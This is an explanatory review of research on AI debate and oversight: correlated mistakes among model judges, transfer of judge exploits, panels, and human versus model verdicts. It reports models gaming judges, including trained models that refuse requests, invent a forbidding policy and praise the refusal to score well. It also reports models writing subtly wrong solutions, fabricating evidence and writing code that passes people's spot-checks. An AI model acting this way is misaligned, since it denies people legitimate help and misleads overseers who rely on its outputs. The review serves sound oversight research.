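Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers train them in similar ways. To measure how alike their mistakes are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a score called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

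Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each picks its answers according to its own stated probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. The score is 0 if observed agreement equals chance agreement, and 1 if the models always agree.

Suppose two judges each decide 80% of debates correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of debates (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 90%, the score is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. Each judge is wrong in 20% of debates, and both are wrong in 15%. So when a debater with the wrong answer persuades one judge, it also persuades the other 75% of the time. With independent judges, that figure would be 20%.

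Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to thousands of difficult questions, without showing them the right answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama scored 51%.

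They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with other developers' models, so the trend can't be explained by companies copying their own models. They therefore warn that a held-out judge is not enough. These models are now old, and the correlations don't show why the mistakes converge. But if the trend has continued, held-out judges have become less independent as they have improved.

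More recent models also share mistakes in specialist subjects. When models got a question wrong in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is worrying for assigned-position debates because experimenters often choose the most tempting wrong answer for a debater to defend.

### Do exploits carry over to other judges?

Some exploits work on one judge but not on closely related models. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven judges on answers that contained no solution. The judges had the correct answer for reference and should have rejected every one. One judge accepted a particular empty answer on 63% of problems, while the model it was built from accepted the same answer on 13%. Another judge accepted each empty answer on at most 0.4% of problems.

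Lyu and colleagues then trained a small model against these judges. A model can learn an exploit only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it, so they multiplied these two rates by the number of answers in each training step to get the expected number of rewards per step. Suppose 4% of the 256 answers in a step are empty. The judge that accepts empty answers 63% of the time would reward about 6.5 of them per step, and the judge that accepts them 13% of the time would reward about 1.3. In the main experiments, the model never learned an exploit that started with fewer than 1.9 expected rewards per step. In all twelve runs where the model exploited the judge, the first exploit it learned was the one with the highest expected number of rewards.

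This suggests a test to run before training, though the test can find only exploits that someone has listed. The researchers also had to add the empty answers to the model's earlier training, because the model almost never produced them on its own.

The judge that was easier to exploit was also more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%. In Wang's experiments, by contrast, better judges accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of training. The kinds of exploit may explain the difference. Wang's models learned to write fluent solutions with mistakes, rather than strange empty answers. One solution set out the sum of 5, 8 and 28 correctly but got 31. Ordinary test answers contain many mistakes like this, so a judge's accuracy on them is a useful guide to whether it will catch such solutions. But a judge can do well on the test and still accept empty answers, because the test includes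 few of them.

Judges of similar size varied widely in how often they accepted even fluent mistakes. Late in Wang's training runs, judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of a small model's wrong answers. Wang trained a separate copy of the model with each judge, so these figures measure how exploitable each judge was, not whether an exploit for one would work on another.

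In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) optimized responses for one judge's scores and found that three judges not used in the optimization also scored them higher. However, accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions was 44.2%, compared with 45.9% without the optimization.

The most troubling example comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. They then used these smaller models as judges to train other models to follow general instructions. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

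With the judges that didn't reason, the training judge's scores kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's began to fall, which looked like exploitation of one judge. With the reasoning judges, the trained models learned to refuse a request, invent a policy that prohibited it and then praise the refusal, even though the judges' instructions already contained a rule against outputs designed to win high scores. The researchers found this by reading the outputs. The scores from gpt-oss-120b had also become very high, as they would have if the outputs had really improved.

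The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. When GPT-4.1 judged a creative writing benchmark, a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. The scores from this unseen judge alone would have made the training look successful.

The judges weren't fully independent, because the smaller ones had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Still, the result suggests that improving a training judge can make the unseen-judge test less useful. A better judge has fewer weaknesses that are unique to it, so the exploits that still work on it are more likely to work on other good judges too.

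None of these experiments gave the trained model an opponent. In a debate, a critic could point out that the policy was invented. But a critic can also exploit an error that judges share, and a judge not used in training would be no better at noticing that.

### Do panels of judges help?

A panel could make exploitation harder by requiring a debater to persuade several models at once. How much harder depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

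k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above about 2.6.

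The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But a comparison of chatbot answers gave a similar result, with the nine judges worth about two independent ones.

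*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat more favorable estimate, that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Using different models helped a little, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of fifteen models answered correctly 98.4% of the time, but their majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

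Asking one judge several times is cheaper but removes only random error. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo, errors after debates fell by 19%, and more votes did not reduce them further. After consultancies, voting slightly lowered accuracy. A judge that tends to agree with whoever is speaking will usually do so on every vote.

These studies measured panels on finished answers, and panels could do worse when debaters are trained against them. Suppose one exploit persuades a single judge 90% of the time and never persuades four others, while a second persuades all five 40% of the time. Training against that single judge favors the first exploit. If the reward is the average verdict of all five, the first exploit earns 0.18 and the second earns 0.40, so training no longer favors one judge's quirk but instead favors an error that all five make. The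 average correlation on ordinary questions may understate this problem, because training selects for the unusual cases in which every judge is wrong.

Training against a panel of judges also leaves fewer independent models to serve as unseen judges, and agreement between the panel and the unseen judges is weak evidence that either is right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) offers a partial check that needs no answer key, using contradictions in models' answers to put a lower limit on how much error they share. For example, if several judges accept both a claim and its opposite, each must be wrong at least once. But the check cannot detect an error if the judges all consistently accept the same false claim and reject its opposite.

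## Would the gains survive a change to human judges?

The studies that trained debaters to win all used model judges. People may not make the mistakes that language models share, so a debater that has learned to exploit those mistakes could lose its advantage with a human judge. But people have weaknesses too, and a model trained on human writing or verdicts may have picked up some of them. A few experiments have optimized text against a model and then shown it to people.

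### Sentences chosen to convince a model

The earliest of these experiments, in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019), used agents that quoted sentences from a passage rather than writing arguments. The judge was BERT, an early language model that the team had trained to answer multiple-choice questions from English exams. Each agent had one answer to support, right or wrong, and looked for the sentence that would most raise the probability the judge gave that answer.

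A search agent tested every sentence in a passage on the judge and kept the one that worked best. A learned agent used the judge's responses in training to predict its response to each sentence, without running the judge on that passage.

The researchers then showed people the question, the possible answers and the chosen sentence, but not the rest of the passage. The table shows how often people picked the answer the sentence was meant to support. It covers 100 questions with four answers each, and five people judged each combination of question and answer.

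| Who chose the sentence | When supporting the right answer | When supporting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no sentence shown) | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Other people | 75.1% | 30.4% |
| Search agent | 68.4% | 28.4% |
| Learned agent | 74.6% | 31.1% |

Sentences chosen to convince BERT also convinced people, and the learned agent's choices worked about as well as sentences chosen by people. But this was true for wrong answers as well as right ones. A sentence from the learned agent roughly doubled how often people picked a particular wrong answer.

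Search agents were especially good at convincing the judge they had consulted, but worse than learned agents at convincing people. Perez and colleagues suspect that trying every sentence sometimes turns up one that affects the judge for no good reason. In a passage about a Chinese tower, search agents convinced the judge of two wrong former names using sentences that support neither. Such quirks would be hard for a learned agent to predict, so it would seldom choose those sentences. This suggests that more direct optimization against a judge carries over less well to people. However, the difference was only a few points, and it did not appear on a second set of questions.

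The team also had agents for all the answers compete, and showed people the combined evidence. On the first set of questions, people were right up to 73.2% of the time after reading about three sentences, compared with 82.3% after reading the whole passage. The 73.2% came from agents that only matched words in the passage to words in the answers. With agents optimized against BERT, people were right between 65.7% and 72.4% of the time. With sentences picked only for their similarity to the question, they were right about 69% of the time, so optimizing against a better model judge brought no clear benefit to people on these questions.

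### Solutions written for a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI to write solutions that a weaker model could check. The problems were grade-school mathematics. Each round of training had two steps:

1. A small verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using the answer key and solutions from earlier rounds.
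2. A much larger model, the prover, learns two roles by reinforcement learning. The "helpful" prover earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

To test whether solutions written for the verifier were also easier for people to check, the team gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. They excluded four contractors who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's work. By the end, they could check it as well as the starting model's work, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved even more, but people found its solutions much harder to check.

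The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one late solution, two roommates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and 400 square feet to the gallon. The prover added up the areas correctly, and its only error was writing that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25. That raised the number of gallons needed from three to four and each roommate's share from $75 to $100.

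People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, which suggests that deception learned against a small model can work on humans. But this was a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the result. Learning should have made people more accurate, but fatigue alone could explain the decline.

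One variant of the experiment was closer to debate training without an answer key. The prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for the verifier's approval, although the verifier still learned from the key between rounds. In the same pilot, people didn't clearly get better or worse at judging its solutions. The main method's benefit to people may therefore depend on rewarding the prover for correctness, which isn't possible on questions without known answers.

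The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that people found hard to follow, and one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power led to gibberish. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If the pattern is real, the most capable model judge isn't necessarily the best stand-in for a person.

### People judging selected arguments

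Khan and colleagues gave people debates with written arguments on both sides, which neither experiment above did. They used best-of-16 arguments from GPT-4-Turbo about stories the judges could not read. They recruited 30 people as judges and kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed best with the others' and whose explanations were clearest. They did not choose judges by accuracy, because that would have required the answer key.

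The test phase produced 953 verdicts on 47 questions. People were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, while the GPT-4-Turbo judge scored 76% and 54%. Letting people question the debaters between rounds made no difference to their accuracy in debates. Discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and people were right on 94% of those. The model judge was generally overconfident, while people in debates were slightly underconfident.

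The researchers read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts to find the causes, and often found more than one per verdict. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In 26% it had failed to answer its opponent properly, and in 25% the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it.

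These causes suggest that more skillful debaters would help people more, because most of the mistakes in debates came from the honest side. But the researchers already knew the right answer when they looked for causes, which made it easier to spot the quotation a debater should have used.

The 88% accuracy shows that people can judge well when a model has selected the arguments, but not that the selection helped them. Before the main test, the team ran seven smaller experiments with human judges, the first of which used GPT-4 with no selection. Across all eight, people's accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%. The questions being debated differed each time, so that range could hide a gain of a few points from selection, but a large gain is unlikely.

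Khan and colleagues also tested whether weaker debaters make people less accurate, collecting 519 human verdicts on two debaters that model judges had rated lower. People were less accurate with both than with GPT-4-Turbo. This agrees with the link between skill and accuracy found with model judges, though the questions again varied and most of the difference in skill came from using different models.

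| Debater | Elo rating from model judges | Human accuracy in debates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | 141 | 88% |
| Claude 2.1, best of 4 | 79 | Lower |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | −60 | Lower, and close to Claude 2.1 |

Human judges reached very similar accuracy with the two weaker debaters, although the 139-point gap between them means that Claude 2.1 should win about 69% of their debates against each other before a model judge. The researchers concluded that people and models probably find different things persuasive. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because people never judged the two debaters against each other and a more persuasive debater doesn't always make judges more accurate.

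### Do people and models reach the same verdicts?

A more direct approach is to give the same debates to human and model judges. Valentine, a coauthor of Khan and colleagues' paper, described one such comparison in an online discussion. The team had GPT-4 judge debates people had written for the earlier study by Michael and colleagues. Its verdicts agreed with the human judges' much more often in debates than in consultancies.

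Those debaters were writing for people and didn't know that a model would judge them. Valentine expected debaters who did know to try "weird adversarial strategies", and would not have been surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. Valentine considered the models of early 2024 far more vulnerable to such attacks than people are. If so, training against a model judge would be riskier than training against a person, but many of the tricks learned in training should fail on people.

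In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o argued both sides and could cite sources. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

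GPT-4o judging the same kind of debate was right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as people. But it reached the same verdict as the human judge in only 67.9% of debates. If the two accuracy figures apply to the same debates, they break down like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 54% | 16% |
| Model wrong | 16% | 14% |

The person was also wrong in 14 of the 30 debates that the model misjudged (47%), compared with the 30% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. People and the model therefore share some weaknesses, but the other 16 debates misled only the model. A debater trained on the model's verdicts would earn reward in many debates that it would lose before a person.

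Two human judges would also disagree fairly often, especially in a group where half were chosen for their opposing beliefs. A model judge can't be expected to predict one person's verdicts better than another person could, so 67.9% agreement may be reasonable for this group.

After a consultancy, the model and the person agreed only 52.2% of the time, which is close to chance. This fits the pattern Valentine reported. With one speaker, a verdict depends heavily on how much the judge trusts that speaker, and models and people may differ more in that trust than in how they compare two cases.

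Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o each participant's age, politics and pandemic beliefs and told it to judge as that person. These judges were right up to 78.5% of the time, better than both people and the ordinary model. The researchers see this as promising for supervising advanced AI. But the personas did not make the model better at imitating the participants. In debates, the judges with personas agreed with the real people 66.1% of the time, no more often than the ordinary model did. Two judges with these accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated.

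This study didn't train GPT-4o to win debates or select its arguments for how likely they were to win. It therefore compares judges on ordinary debates and can't show how much their verdicts would diverge if a debater were optimized against one of them.

### People can be exploited too

A person who doesn't share a model's quirks may still believe a persuasive false argument. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary training can teach a model to write such arguments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model against an automatic stand-in for human ratings. The researchers trained small models this way and had people check the results.

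For questions about long stories, two models stood in for human judges. One was trained on verdicts from the human judges in Khan and colleagues' research, and the other on general preferences from a public website where people compare chatbots. For programming, a solution earned reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot showed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The verdicts from this stand-in had a 0.59 correlation with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

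People had three minutes to check an answer about a story, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often afterward. The table shows how often people accepted wrong work, using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

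| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, imitation of Khan and colleagues' judges | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the stories, the models learned to make up convincing evidence, quote selectively and keep a false argument consistent. On programming, they learned to write tangled code that passed the tests people tried. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test people tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the first test people tried. When the researchers trained a model on the answer key instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

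This result complicates the case for tuning a model judge on human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did. Such a judge should have fewer weaknesses peculiar to models. But it has also learned to make people's mistakes, so a debater that learns to exploit it is more likely to exploit people as well.

Political persuasion experiments show something similar on a much larger scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the opinions of 76,977 people in Britain on 707 issues. One of their methods closely resembles how debaters select arguments. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one that a scoring model, trained on 56,283 conversations, predicted would change the person's mind most.

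With open models, this selection shifted opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points on average. For a small Llama model, it raised the effect from about 6 points to 9. The gain was much smaller with commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less. Selection by a model can make text more persuasive to people, at least when the scoring model was trained on people's reactions.

The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. But Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters also learned to offer more evidence, but software checked that their quotations were real. The political conversations had no such check, so a model could persuade people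 with claims that only sounded like evidence.

More recent experiments suggest that the size of these effects depends on the model and the setting. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested an instruction to use factual information and reports that prompting had a significant but uneven effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation with a chatbot shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, ten times as much as the covert persuasion. Persuasion in a debate is also open, so knowing what the conversation is about gives a judge little protection.

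None of the trained or selected models in these experiments faced an opponent. They are closer to consultancy than to debate.

### What an opponent changes

Michael and colleagues tested human judges against debaters who were already good at persuading people, most of them members of New York University's debate team. Debaters scored higher the more confident the judge was in the answer they defended, and a leaderboard ranked them, so even those defending the wrong answer had a reason to persuade the judge.

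Judges were right 84% of the time after these debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were only 68% as long. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of them, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or just after changing sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. In consultancies, 52% of the errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

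Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the debater and consultant, still with human judges, and found no difference between debate and consultancy. Compared with GPT-4, the human speakers made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. They take this as evidence that a speaker's skill helps the judge only when there is an opponent. Khan and colleagues later found the same pattern with model judges.

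But people and GPT-4 differ in more than skill. The first of Khan and colleagues' smaller experiments also used GPT-4 without selection, and there debate beat consultancy with human judges. The prompts or the rules must therefore explain part of the difference, so the earlier comparison isn't simply a test of how skill affects accuracy.

A quotation checker would have flagged the invented quotations in Wen and colleagues' study, and an opponent could have answered the selective ones with the missing context. Subtle reasoning errors are harder to counter, because the opponent has to find the error and then explain it to a judge who is short of time. The human debates don't show how well this works in mathematics or programming, because they were all about stories that the judge could not read.

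### An experiment that would answer the question

The missing experiment would follow one debater through training and have people judge it at several stages:

1. Save copies of the debater at the start, middle and end of training against a model judge, and do the same for a consultant.
2. On new questions, have each saved debater argue against its own copy to measure judge accuracy, and against the starting version to measure its win rate.
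3. Give the same transcripts to the training judge, an unseen model and people who don't know which version wrote them.
4. Let each person judge only one debate per question, because a second debate about the same story would reveal facts from the first.

Only better arguments should raise both the debater's win rate with human judges and those judges' accuracy, as with an unseen model judge. Comparing the unseen model's results with the human results would show whether a cheap test with another model can predict how the debater does with people.

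The win rate is fairly cheap to measure. About 200 independent verdicts are enough to detect that people favor the trained debater 60% of the time instead of 50%. A small change in accuracy takes far more. Suppose people are right 73% of the time with the starting debater and 77% with the final one, a rise about as large as the one Arnesen and colleagues found with their model judge. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each stage needs

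n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

verdicts, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the 80% chance of detection. This gives 7.84 × (0.197 + 0.177) / 0.0016, or about 1,800 verdicts per stage.

The main human test by Khan and colleagues had 953 verdicts split among four formats, or about 240 each. With accuracies near 75%, comparing groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. The test could easily have missed a four-point gain from optimization.

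The figure of 1,800 also assumes independent verdicts, but people judging the same debate tend to be right or wrong together. If six people judge each debate and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.2, the number required doubles to about 3,700 per stage. Using the same questions at every stage would reduce that number, because differences in question difficulty would no longer add noise to the comparison.

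This would take many hours of human judging, but it is feasible. The debates in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes each to judge. At that speed, 1,800 verdicts at each of two stages would take about 660 hours, which is less than the more than a thousand hours that human judges spent on Khan and colleagues' research.

The experimenters should also tell half of the human judges the right answer after each debate, as Michael and colleagues did. Unlike a frozen model judge, a person who learns that confident accusations were often false may stop believing them. If the trained debater's lead shrinks only among the judges who get this feedback, the debater was relying partly on tricks that people can learn to recognize.
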